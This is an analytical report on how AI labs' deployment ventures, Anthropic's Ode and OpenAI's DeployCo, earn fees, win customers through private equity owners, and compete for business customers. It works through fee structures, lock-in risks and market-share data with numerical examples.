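The saving might not cover the fee by itself. Suppose a company like LogicGate signs 100 new customers a year, each paying $120,000 annually from the day the software is ready. Having the software ready 30 days earlier would bring in about $1 million more a year, so a $3 million project would take three years to pay for itself. If customers pay from the day they sign, faster set-up adds no subscription revenue, and the company has to recover the fee through lower labour costs or happier customers.

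If LogicGate owns the agent and sells it to 50 companies for $40,000 a year each, it earns $2 million a year before costs, twice what it would earn from the faster start. That revenue may explain why a software company would pay millions for a tool that saves a month. A physician network has no software business, so it would have more trouble doing the same.

### Arguing over what would have happened anyway

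LogicGate paid a fixed fee, so it and Ode didn't have to agree on how much of the improvement was due to the agent, as they would have with an outcome-based fee.

A similar company might agree to pay $50,000 for each day the project cuts from its average set-up time. If the average falls from 120 days to 90, the supplier bills for 30 days, or $1.5 million. The company might object that set-up times were already falling by about 10 days a year, and that it had also released a simpler version of its software, which saved another eight. It would then argue that the average would have been 102 days without the project, so it owes for 12 days, or $600,000.

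The supplier replies that the customer signed larger clients than usual that year, and larger clients take longer to set up. It argues that the average would have risen to 125 days without the agent, so the project saved 35 days and the fee should be $1.75 million. Both sides accept that set-up now takes 90 days, but their fee calculations differ by more than $1 million because they disagree about how long it would have taken without the agent, which nobody can observe.

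Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos separate these two problems. An AI system that records its own activity can make measurement more precise, but the records don't show what caused the improvement. Their formula for how much of the variable fee should depend on results is:

weight on results ÷ weight on the supplier's inputs = noise in the cost records ÷ noise in the results

Noise here means variance, a measure of how widely a figure varies for reasons unrelated to the supplier's effort. Suppose the cost records have a variance of 1 and the results a variance of 9, of which 5 comes from poor measurement and 4 from uncertainty about what caused them. The ratio is 1 to 9, so results should determine 10% of the variable fee. Perfect measurement would remove the 5 and change the ratio to 1 to 4, raising the share to 20%. More data of the same kind can't raise it further. The economists conclude that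 where causes are hard to separate, a mixture of fees is the best permanent arrangement. On that view, Ode's fixed fee with a bonus need not be a step towards charging only for results.

The two companies in the example could reduce the uncertainty by randomly assigning 40 new clients, 20 to the agent and 20 to the old procedure. If set-up took an average of 90 days with the agent and 108 with the old procedure, they could agree on a saving of 18 days and a fee of $900,000. But set-up times vary a great deal between clients. If the standard deviation were 30 days, an 18-day saving measured on only 40 clients would be consistent with a true saving of anywhere from nothing to about 37 days. A large company with thousands of clients could measure the saving much more precisely, so outcome-based fees are harder to apply to the mid-sized companies that Ode was created to serve.

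A target based on a division's EBITDA makes the same problem worse, because prices, wages and the loss of one big client all affect profit. Sales are easier to count. Hyde, a competitor backed by Bain Capital Ventures and General Catalyst, ties nearly half of its contracted revenue to results such as car sales targets, according to Le Fil IA. It sends two engineers for about four weeks and also charges a recurring platform fee. Short projects limit what Hyde can lose on any one customer. But a dealer's sales can still rise for reasons unrelated to Hyde's work, such as a manufacturer's price cut.

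Ode negotiates the terms of its bonuses after a customer has signed and Ode's engineers have collected data in an exploratory phase. The data give both sides a better starting figure than they would have had on the first day. But the customer commits to the project before it knows what success will cost, then bargains with engineers who may understand the likely savings better than its own managers do.

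## Private equity portfolios as a source of customers

About half of Ode's customers in November came from its own investors' portfolios. That is a quick start, although Ode may have inherited some of those customers from Fractional. Investors can evidently bring in customers, but it is less clear how many, or whether an owner's backing makes an AI project more likely to work.

### What an owner offers a supplier

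Axios argued in March that partnering with a private equity firm is much faster than approaching each of its companies separately. This matters most for mid-sized customers. Suppose winning any customer takes $150,000 of salespeople's time. A large bank that brings in $3 million of profit easily covers that, but a manufacturer that brings in $200,000 barely does. If an introduction from the private equity firm that owns the manufacturer cuts the cost to $30,000, the smaller customer becomes worth pursuing.

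Anthropic says these mid-sized companies are also the ones that most need outside engineers. Private equity firms own many of them, so the reasons for seeking mid-sized customers and for bringing in private equity investors reinforce each other.

Activant Capital's *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026) asked why OpenAI and Anthropic had not relied more on Accenture or Deloitte. One likely reason is that a consulting firm has to persuade each client, while a private equity firm with a majority stake can usually choose the board and replace the chief executive. In March, two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI's investors would get influence over how their portfolio companies used its technology, according to Oninvest's *OpenAI prepares $10 billion joint venture with private equity funds*. The four lead firms would also have seats on the venture's board.

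An owner with several similar companies can repeat a successful project. Parekh reported in August that Ode's engineers were mapping auditors' work for AI agents at two accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly. Much of what they learn about checking invoices at one firm should apply at the other. But the two firms may compete for clients, so each has a reason to limit what the engineers reuse at the other. Most portfolios also include a wider mix of businesses. Blackstone, for example, owns both Citrin Cooperman and Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers and has little use for a tool for auditors.

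The number of companies that owners can influence is probably smaller than the headline figures. OpenAI's figure of more than 2,000 sponsored businesses includes those of its consulting partners. Bloomberg, quoted in Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *AI partnerships at PE firms could put millions of jobs at risk* (2026), described the 2,000 as "portfolio companies and clients", and clients can ignore their advisers. In a joint press release also published by GIC (2026), Anthropic's partners did not specify how many of their "hundreds of companies" the investors controlled.

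### How a cost saving raises a company's value

Buyers often price a company as a multiple of its yearly earnings. A company that earns $20 million and sells for eight times earnings is worth $160 million. If AI saves it $2 million a year, earnings rise to $22 million and the company is worth $176 million at the same multiple, a gain of $16 million for the owner before the cost of the project.

Debt increases the owner's percentage gain. If the company owes $90 million, the owner's shares are worth $70 million before the project and $86 million after it, a rise of 23%. A private equity firm that plans to sell in three years therefore has a strong reason to want the saving to appear in the accounts by then.

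Costs reduce this gain considerably. Suppose the engineers charge $3 million, and running and maintaining the system costs $500,000 a year. The yearly saving is then $1.5 million, which adds $12 million to the company's value, or $9 million after the engineers' fee. A careful buyer may also expect competitors to install similar tools and cut their prices. If the buyer believes only half the saving will last, the owner's gain falls to $3 million.

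The multiple can also change. If buyers paid seven times earnings instead of eight, the company would be worth about $150 million even with the full $1.5 million saving, which is less than it was worth before the project began.

Savings of this kind mostly come from labour. At $80,000 a person, $2 million would pay for 25 employees. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns against the industry's treatment of workers, warned in May that the deals could speed up job cuts, and noted that none of the announcements discussed the effect on staff. It counted 71 large American companies in the portfolios concerned, with almost 2 million employees. That figure is their total workforce, not an estimate of job losses.

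Owners can also use AI to increase sales. Ode's engineers work at Chamberlain in teams of three, helping to build a "digital doorman" business around home cameras that recognise familiar faces and announce packages. According to Parekh's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Chamberlain now expects the business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030, compared with a maximum of $160 million before the venture. At a 20% profit margin, the extra $340 million would add $68 million to yearly earnings, far more than most cost-cutting projects could. But the forecast comes from a company whose owner has a stake in Ode, and much of the revenue would depend on how many cameras Chamberlain sells.

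### Why the investors wanted a stake

According to Axios, one motive for private equity firms was that they might be building "AI-native versions of McKinsey", which could be very profitable investments. 赵 reported that Peter McGoohan, a partner at TPG, expected the AI services market to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Patrick Healy, chief executive of Hellman & Friedman, hoped to build "the definitive enterprise AI services platform" and also expected "substantial" near-term value for his firm's existing companies.

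Private equity firms had a defensive reason to back these ventures, which was to learn about a technology that threatened their holdings. They had bought many software companies, and AI was making software cheaper to write and easier to replace. In February, David Sambur, co-head of private equity at Apollo, warned of a "multi-car pileup" in software investing (Bloomberg, *Apollo Sees Prolonged Period of Software Pain for Private Equity*, 2026). Less than three months later, Apollo joined the backers of Anthropic's venture.

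Private equity firms marked down their software holdings by an average of 7.9% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 0.3% for holdings in all other sectors, according to Bain & Company figures cited by ION Analytics. Didymus (2026) reported in *Software sell-off reaches private equity portfolios as global buyout returns turn negative* that falling software valuations helped push returns on buyouts worldwide below zero that quarter.

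The real decline may be larger, because private equity firms have a lot of freedom in valuing companies whose shares are not publicly traded. Mutual funds, which must follow stricter procedures, cut the value of nearly 50 private software companies by an average of 20% in the same quarter, according to 中财网's *AI冲击软件投资 共同基金大砍私募估值20%* (2026) ("AI hits software investments: mutual funds slash private valuations by 20%"). But the two groups of companies differ, since the mutual funds' list includes the design platform Canva and the games developer Epic Games, which are not typical buyouts. The same funds raised the value of their AI and chip holdings by 40%.

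The Economist's *AI & interest rates are shaking private equity tech portfolios* found that the valuations of listed American software companies had fallen over five years from eight times yearly revenue to three. Between 2019 and 2022, private equity firms paid a median of nine times revenue in their 25 largest purchases of listed software companies. A company bought for $900 million on revenue of $100 million would be worth $300 million at today's multiple, or $600 million if its revenue had doubled since.

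AI was only one cause. Interest rates also rose, which makes debt more expensive and future profits worth less today, and some buyers had paid too much. Technology buyouts completed between 2020 and 2022 returned a median of 2.1 times the money invested, compared with 2.9 times for those completed from 2010 to 2019, according to Bain & Company figures reported by S&P Global. Bain & Company is an investor in DeployCo and advises private equity firms on AI, but the stock market figures do not depend on its estimates.

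*SaaS buyout multiples collapse from 20.4x to 11.7x* (Didymus, 2026) reported a drop in what private equity firms were paying for companies that rent out software online. If those are multiples of earnings, the value of a company that earns $20 million has fallen from $408 million to $234 million. Using AI to save $2 million would recover only $23 million of the $174 million lost.

A stake in Ode isn't much of a hedge either. A firm with $10 billion in software companies would lose $790 million on a 7.9% markdown, and a $300 million investment in Ode would have to grow to nearly $1.1 billion to offset the loss. The stake may be worth more for the knowledge it brings, because an investor that learns early which tasks models can take over will have a better idea of which software companies to sell. Emergence Capital, a venture capital firm, gave learning as a reason for its own investment in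 DeployCo in *The Deployment Era Is Here*.

Private equity firms also had to answer to the pension funds and other clients whose money they manage, who were waiting longer for their cash because sales of software companies had slowed. Buyouts of software companies fell to about $50 billion in the first five months of 2026, from about $88 billion a year earlier, according to Private Equity Wire's *Software buyout market slumps to post-pandemic low* (2026). The Information noted that the two ventures became public just before the Milken Institute's annual conference, where the firms were about to meet their clients.

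### Whether an owner can make a company use AI well

OpenAI argued that private equity firms have "deep, repeatable experience" in changing how their companies operate. As owners, these firms can also settle some problems that an outside engineer cannot. For example, if the finance and customer service departments both refuse to give up control of a database, the owner can tell them to share it.

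But ordering a company to adopt a system doesn't provide the knowledge the system needs. In the network of physician practices, staff who think the project will eliminate their jobs may not mention that one insurer expects a phone call first. The owner could then report progress on the new system while staff kept correcting its drafts by hand.

Private equity firms have been trying to spread AI through their portfolios for some time. Bain & Company's *Global Private Equity Report* described Vista Equity Partners, which specialises in software, as having an "internal army" to help its more than 85 companies. Blackstone began its data science work in 2015 and now has more than 50 full-time specialists, according to Accordion's *Private markets managers step up AI adoption but pace varies* (2026). The same article found that portfolio companies were adopting AI more slowly than their owners,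 so ten years of in-house expertise had not closed the gap.

One reason may be that Blackstone has less than one specialist for every five of the more than 270 companies it owns, and those specialists also work on its own deals. In Blackstone's *AI at Scale*, Rodney Zemmel, who leads the team that works with those companies, sorts them into three groups: those where AI is central, those where it could bring a real benefit, and a fast-shrinking group where it hardly matters. Ode gives Blackstone more engineers for the first two groups. In PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026), Zemmel said he liked the seniority of Ode's team, which was "not like a bunch of kids who just learned AI".

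Even so, Ode is small compared with the portfolios it could serve. Its 160 engineers would make about 53 teams of three, and those teams also have to serve outside customers and the companies of seven other investors.

OpenAI did not compare AI projects at private equity portfolio companies with projects at similar companies under other owners, which would test its claim about private equity's experience. Without that comparison, an owner's support is better evidence that a company will sign a contract than that it will benefit much from it.

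### Whether managers can say no

A chief executive can refuse a supplier that the company's owner recommends, but may have to explain why to the people who set their pay. Many of the ventures' investors lack this influence over some of the companies they invest in. A venture capital firm such as Sequoia usually owns a minority of a company and can only introduce the supplier.

So far, Blackstone does not appear to have forced Ode on its companies. According to Le Fil IA, Ode had only several dozen customers in November, so most of Blackstone's more than 270 companies cannot have been among them. This doesn't prove that managers were free to choose, because Ode may have lacked the engineers to serve more customers.

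The Private Equity Stakeholder Project also objected that the deals give owners a reason to favour tools they have invested in. Suppose Ode offers to build a system for $3 million and a rival offers an equally good one for $2.5 million. If Blackstone owns 80% of the customer, choosing Ode costs Blackstone $400,000. If Blackstone also owns a fifth of Ode, and Ode makes a $1 million profit on the job, Blackstone's share of that profit is $200,000. On these figures, Blackstone would lose $200,000 overall by favouring Ode.

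That changes if someone is about to value Ode. If buyers valued it at three times its latest annual sales, the $3 million contract would add $9 million to Ode's value and $1.8 million to Blackstone's stake, much more than the $400,000. The gains and losses may also go to different people, because private equity firms run several funds with different clients. If one fund holds the customer and another holds the stake in Ode, the first fund's clients pay for the second fund's gain. An owner could address most of these problems by asking for at least one competing bid and disclosing its stake to its funds' clients.

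DeployCo's investors may have less reason to promote its services than Ode's backers have to promote Ode's. If DeployCo's investors have a guaranteed minimum return, as reported, extra sales only reduce what OpenAI owes them until DeployCo's own returns exceed that minimum. Ode's backers reportedly have no such guarantee, so every contract affects the value of their shares. This gives them a stronger motive to find customers for Anthropic, but also a sharper conflict of interest.

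### Dependence on one developer's models

Constellation Research's *LLM giants just love private equity partnerships* (2026) pointed out that most of these deals standardise on a single model family, and the best model this year may not be the best next year. IBM had made the same criticism in a press release three days before the ventures became public. The release, reprinted in Vietnam Investment Review's *Private equity faces AI implementation challenge despite potential* (2026), argued that companies would gain more from a mixture of models fitted to their own data. It also advertised a multi-model service that IBM was selling to private equity firms. Constellation Research noted that IBM wanted a share of this business but added that it "isn't wrong".

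IBM's best point was that the freedom to change models could determine whether a company is "an asset or a liability at exit", when its owner sells it. Suppose a portfolio company spends $400,000 a year on Claude and the price rises by half. Annual earnings fall by $200,000, so at eight times earnings the company is worth $1.6 million less. If moving to another model cost $300,000, the owner would pay that and avoid most of the loss. If moving meant rebuilding the system for $3 million, a buyer would notice that the company was stuck with the higher price.

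Ode's founders respond that their "Claude-first" approach, as Dina described it, allows rival models where Claude does not fit, and that customers own the software Ode builds. A customer who keeps a good set of test cases can use them to check fairly quickly whether a new model works. Knowing one model very well can also help engineers, since much of their job is predicting where it will fail.

But Ode's engineers recommend which model to use, and Anthropic owns part of Ode. DeployCo's launch statement describes connecting OpenAI's models to a customer's systems and mentions no other models. A company that hires either venture could protect itself by requiring the engineers to keep the connection to the model separate from the rest of the software and to hand over the test cases at the end. This would add a little to the project's cost and make a threat to switch to another developer's model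 believable.

### The exclusivity rule and Goldman Sachs

When the talks became public in March, Axios thought it unlikely that either venture would demand exclusivity, but by 5 May it had heard that the terms barred shareholders in each venture from investing in the other. Neither developer mentioned such a rule in its announcement, but the published lists of investors fit it except for Goldman Sachs, which appears on both. Axios confirmed on 11 May that Goldman was the only firm to back both ventures.

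Axios suggested, with some irony, that this was the benefit of being a bank that both developers wanted for their stock market listings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists Goldman Sachs first among the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors. This is consistent with Axios's suggestion but does not prove it, because Goldman Sachs is a usual choice for large listings and might well have got the job without investing in Ode. The bank also had an ordinary reason to invest. Marc Nachmann, who runs its asset management business, said Ode could help the many companies that business owns.

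The rule would stop an investor from backing both ventures, but it does not appear to stop a portfolio company from buying the other developer's models. It also did not keep Blackstone away from other suppliers. Bloomberg reported that the firm was in talks with Google the day after Anthropic's venture became public. The rule probably does more to stop one investor from learning both ventures' prices and plans than to divide up the customers.

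### The firms that declined

At least two private equity firms turned down both ventures, according to the Reuters story of 23 March. Two people said those firms had doubts about the ventures' economics, flexibility and likely profits. One of the firms was Thoma Bravo, among the largest buyers of software companies. A person familiar with the decision said the firm's managing partner, Orlando Bravo, questioned whether the ventures would be profitable in the long run and noted that many of his companies were already using AI tools.

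Thoma Bravo's companies write software, so they already employ engineers and have less need for outside ones. Since mid-2023 its funds have bought nearly 30 companies focused on AI, worth nearly $3.5 billion in all, and the firm told its investors that its portfolio expected about $5.2 billion in revenue from AI this year (Insurance Journal's *Software Buyout King Orlando Bravo Attempts an AI-Era Reboot* (2026)). Each company decides what counts as AI revenue, so the figure may include a lot of revenue from older software with a new AI feature. Still, the firm had decided that it could spend heavily on AI without a stake in either venture.

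Other investors told Reuters that a large private equity firm can already call OpenAI or Anthropic directly, without committing any capital. They thought some firms were joining mainly to show their own clients a clearer AI strategy, and that only the lead investors, with board seats and better terms, would gain much. This is a serious objection to the investors' case for the deals, because a firm that could get the same models and advice without investing would gain only a share of the services business and perhaps earlier access to engineers. That access could be valuable while engineers are scarce, but it would lose its value as more people learned the job.

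The objection weakens the developers' case less, because OpenAI and Anthropic gained investors with a financial reason to introduce customers, which a free phone call would not have given them. Carlyle, KKR and EQT had not joined either venture by mid-May, and Axios asked whether they might see more value in staying independent.

### Who the first customers were

Anthropic announced a service for mid-sized companies but did not define "mid-sized." Some of the early customers fit that description better than others. LogicGate and Sphera sell software, Baker Tilly is one of the largest accounting firms in the United States, and Chamberlain expects to put three million cameras on homes this year. None of these is much like a community bank without its own engineers, but Ode has named only a few of the several dozen customers it had by November. Ode also plans to sell to many companies that private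 equity firms don't own.

Some companies in private equity portfolios are large rather than mid-sized. The 71 companies on the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's list each have more than 7,000 employees, and the average is about 28,000.

DeployCo fits the theory less well. At the end of July it was still choosing its first customers, giving priority to OpenAI's long-standing clients. BBVA was already using OpenAI's engineers, so no private equity firm had to introduce it. TPG did bring in Conservice, but that was one company out of the 2,000. By the end of the summer, DeployCo's investors had supplied $4 billion but, judging by public announcements, had brought in very few customers.

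## The contest for business customers

Anthropic overtook OpenAI among business customers in the same weeks that the two labs launched their ventures. Ramp, an American company that handles other businesses' expenses, tracks how many of its customers pay each lab. In March 2026, 35.2% of them paid OpenAI and 30.6% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*. In April, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Ramp published the April result on 12 May, the day after OpenAI launched DeployCo.

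OpenAI was therefore courting private equity firms while its lead, which had been 11 points in February, was disappearing. Over the previous year, Anthropic had quadrupled its share of these businesses while OpenAI's had barely grown, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026).

### Three measures of who is ahead

Which lab leads can depend on whether the measure is the share of firms paying it, its share of spending on model access, or its total revenue. Suppose 100 firms buy AI. Sixty pay lab A $10,000 a year each, 39 pay lab B the same amount, and one software company pays lab B $5 million. Lab A has 60% of the customers but receives $600,000, while lab B receives about $5.4 million, or 90% of the spending. If a million private users also pay lab A $240 a year each for its assistant, lab A's total revenue is more than 40 times lab B's.

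About 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses on Ramp, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, describes this group as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

| Measure | Position in spring 2026 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms on Ramp that paid each lab | OpenAI 35.2%, Anthropic 30.6% (March) | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% (October) |
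| Share of business spending on API access, estimated by Menlo Ventures | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% (2025 survey) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31% (September) |
| Revenue | OpenAI had said it would earn more than Anthropic in 2026 | Anthropic $17 billion, OpenAI about $10 billion (third quarter) |

Ramp counts a firm as a customer if it pays a lab anything in a month, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a $20 million contract. The data come from card payments, invoices and bank transfers. Ramp (2026) now covers more than 85,000 American businesses, up from about 50,000 in the spring. It also changed its method in June to track suppliers better (Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*), which may account for some of the rise in both labs' shares since March.

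OpenAI objected to the May result. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) that the company's large projects were "not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp also counts invoices, but a large bank probably doesn't pay them through Ramp. Ramp's customers also seem unusually keen on AI. Just over half of them were paying for it in April, while Goldman Sachs analysts quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up enterprise push* (2026) put adoption among all American businesses at 20%.

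The figures for API spending come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Menlo's 2025 survey, the latest available when the ventures launched, covered 495 American IT decision-makers that November. For the newest edition, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, the polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American decision-makers. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* ("Global business spending on AI reaches $176.8 billion, up 100-fold in three years") (岳, 2026) gives the polling dates as 8 to 26 September.

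The people Menlo surveyed control a little over $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). That is about 2% of Menlo's estimate of the worldwide total. The average company had spent 2.5 times what it planned, but the median company only 1.2 times, so a few heavy buyers raise the totals. Whether the survey includes or misses one of them could noticeably change a lab's measured share. Menlo has lowered its estimate of total spending in 2025 from $37 billion to $33 billion.

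Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a rival venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, got the opposite result. It surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models (a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*). The executives expected OpenAI to receive 53% in 2026 and Anthropic 18%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

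Each investor found that the company it had backed was ahead, but both results could be right because Menlo counted only API spending, while a16z counted all spending on models and looked at larger companies. Both found that Anthropic was gaining, and Anthropic's later revenue suggests that the executives' forecast of 18% was much too low.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* ("OpenAI is trapped in growth") (2026). OpenAI's figure includes revenue from a large consumer business, which had more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users by December, so Anthropic's lead in sales to businesses is probably wider.

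OpenAI is still private, and most reports give its annualised run rate, which extends sales from a recent period over a year, instead of its revenue. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion comes to $40 billion a year, but its run rate at the end of that quarter was about $50 billion. Both figures can be right because sales grew quickly during the quarter. Other discrepancies are harder to explain. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected much higher figures to $50 billion.

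### How deployment could win business

Deployment can raise a lab's sales even if it brings in no new customers. In October, the median firm that paid for AI on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee, while firms in the top tenth spent a median of $801. At those rates, a company with 200 employees would spend about $39,000 a year at the overall median and $1.9 million at the median for the top tenth. If engineers got a company spending the lower amount to spend a tenth of the higher one, its yearly bill would rise about fivefold.

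Most of the companies that private equity firms could introduce to the labs were probably already paying for some AI. In March, 64% of firms on Ramp with private equity backing paid for AI, compared with 45% of firms without institutional investors. Among companies that already paid, the labs were competing over how much AI they used and whose models they chose.

A physician network is unlikely to spend like the top tenth, which includes many software companies whose programmers run coding agents all day. Heavy use can also alarm a customer. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had already used up its 2026 AI budget, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). Axios reported that Kharazian warned in May that Anthropic earns more when customers choose expensive models, even where cheaper ones would do. Ode's engineers can influence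 which models customers choose.

Engineers on site also hear about new uses early. Between June and October, customer support rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. A lab with engineers in several customers' support teams could have noticed this demand growing and proposed a system before those customers asked other suppliers for bids.

Replacing the model in a running system takes work. In the physician network example, the connections to patient records and the rules on who may see those records would work with any model. But the engineers wrote the instructions for Claude and designed the rule for risky cases around its mistakes, so someone would have to revise both and rerun the 500 test cases.

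If that takes 300 hours at $300 an hour, changing models costs $90,000. A network that would save $30,000 a year with the rival model would need three years to recover the cost, so it will probably stay. A bank that would save $1 million a year could pay $900,000 for the change and recover it within a year. Deployment may therefore do more to keep mid-sized customers than large ones, which have larger bills and so can save more by switching.

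Menlo's survey gives some support to the idea that a supplier has an advantage when it is already part of a customer's procedures. Established software companies took 91% of AI spending in IT departments and 68% in human resources, where their products already held the records. In coding, where agents created a new kind of product, newer AI companies took 96%. However, the established companies own the software their customers depend on, whereas Ode gives its software to the customer, so Anthropic keeps only the advantage of having its model in that software.

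Anthropic had a particular reason to want that advantage. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reported an August survey that measured how many companies using a lab's tools for AI agents had made them their main platform. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's tools, 69% had done so, compared with 38% of the 45 that used Anthropic's.

Of the 162 companies that named a main platform, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The samples are small, and a company can spend a lot on Claude while running it through another supplier's platform. But the results suggest that many of Anthropic's customers could leave without rebuilding much.

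### Whether customers can swap models

The argument against lock-in is that a company can replace the model in a well-designed system. Many companies already have a second model available. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both labs early in 2026, up from 8% a year before. He thought they might be using different models for different teams or trying out a second supplier before choosing one. If most of them chose one, the share paying both would shrink.

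The share of firms paying both Anthropic and OpenAI appears to have grown. In October, 44.8% of firms paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. Since the first two figures add up to 85.4%, at least 28.6% of firms must have paid both, or about half of those paying for AI. The same calculation gives 15.4% for March, close to the figure Kharazian had published. Ramp's change of method may explain part of the increase, but there is no sign that customers are settling on one lab.

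Businesses that pay two labs can more easily move work between them, though spending figures can overstate how much work moves. Ramp also tracks spending on tokens, the small pieces of text by which labs charge for API use, among customers that manage this spending with its tool. OpenAI's share of this spending fell from 44.2% to 35.1% in the four weeks to 23 October, while Anthropic's rose from 51.3% to 60.5%.

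A few weeks of spending data are poor evidence that customers have changed supplier. Total token use rose by 37% over the same weeks, and OpenAI's share of it slipped only from 40.2% to 37.2%. These customers therefore used about 27% more of OpenAI's tokens but paid it about 14% less, because its prices had dropped. In Kharazian's figures for October as a whole, spending on OpenAI grew slightly faster than spending on Anthropic.

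OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, took 5.9% of API consumption after its release in November, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its own release, according to 虎嗅网. Some customers who passed over GPT-6.2 may have stayed with GPT-6 rather than gone to a competitor. But buyers were clearly judging each model on its merits, so their systems did not tie them to whatever OpenAI released next.

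Customers also have more frequent chances to leave. In Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026), technology executives reported that the share of their contracts lasting 25 to 36 months had fallen from 55% to 25% by early 2026, and that contracts of 13 to 24 months had become the most common. The survey covers business technology in general, so contracts for AI models may be even shorter.

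OpenAI and Anthropic also face competition from cheaper Chinese models. Businesses have tried these models for particular tasks, but Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible drop in the number of firms paying OpenAI or Anthropic. A firm that moved most of its work to a Chinese model but kept one ChatGPT subscription would still count as a paying customer. In Menlo's survey, models with openly available weights, most of them Chinese, accounted for 19% of American companies' usage but only 4% of their spending.

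Falling prices give the labs a reason to want customers to use their models more, whether or not they can lock those customers in. The average price of a million tokens fell by 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. A customer would have to use about 70% more tokens for its bill to stay the same. Engineers can help make up the difference by finding new tasks for the model.

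Deployment therefore seems better at getting customers to buy more than at keeping them from leaving. At least half of the businesses paying for AI have kept the option to leave, although Kropp's "race to lock in" customers describes a real incentive.

### The stock market motive

In May, Axios wrote that both companies wanted to strengthen business adoption before stock market listings that could come as early as the autumn. Investors watch business adoption because business customers usually bring in more revenue than private users. By 9 June, OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public, which lets a company begin the regulator's review before publishing its accounts. Mergers & Acquisitions' *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO* (2026) cites earlier reports that suggested a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

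Anthropic listed first, raising $81 billion in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). By 4 December its shares were trading 45% above the offer price.

OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months and about 20% below its plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

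Sales of Claude to Ode's clients could have contributed only very little to Anthropic's listing. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brings in $68 billion a year. If Ode had 50 clients and each spent $5 million a year on Claude, the total would be $250 million, or about 0.4% of that. $5 million is a high estimate for a mid-sized company, since for a client with 1,000 employees it comes to more than $400 per employee a month, about 25 times what the median firm on Ramp spends.

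Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times its yearly revenue. If investors valued the $250 million in yearly revenue from Ode at the same multiple, it would add $5.5 billion to Anthropic's value. That would be an excellent return on Anthropic's $300 million investment in Ode, but it would raise Anthropic's share price by only 0.4%, less than many shares move in an ordinary day.

The timing also makes quick sales a less likely motive. Anthropic announced the venture six months before its listing, and such projects often take months to reach production. Ode still had only several dozen customers in November.

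If the listing was a motive, Anthropic probably wanted to influence what investors believed about its future customers. An investor looking at Ramp's data could worry that so much revenue comes from so few firms, and that engineering teams account for 72% of the spending Ramp can assign to a department. A company that installs Claude in clinics and banks partly addresses these worries. Anthropic could have made the same point for less money with a few showcase projects by its existing applied AI team, but these would have done less to build a business outside coding.

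Sales through DeployCo could not have brought OpenAI's growth back to plan this year. A run rate of $50 billion that is 20% below plan is about $12.5 billion short. Closing that gap with clients who spend $5 million a year would take 2,500 of them, which is more than the total number of businesses that DeployCo's partners sponsor.

OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. DeployCo was still choosing its first customers in July, so it can't have caused much of that growth. GPT-6, which came out in September and sold well, is a more likely cause. Its disappointing successor then helped stall growth within weeks. A services company has little effect on revenue in a single quarter or even a year compared with swings of that size, so any argument that starting one was preparation for a listing has to rest on the longer term.

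### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google also moved towards deployment services, although both have been listed companies for decades. By the end of July, Microsoft had its own deployment unit, and 赵's headline presented OpenAI as following Microsoft. Google's talks with Blackstone became public only a day after Anthropic's announcement, so they were probably not a response to it, but they could have been a response to the plans reported in March.

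Microsoft was in a different position from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its assistant, Copilot, had the widest adoption among large companies in Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a July survey of 3,003 American managers. If suppliers needed deployment engineers only to catch a rival, Microsoft should have needed them less than most. A more likely reason for needing them is that AI can be widely adopted but very lightly used, as it was at the companies whose executives reported no gain in productivity.

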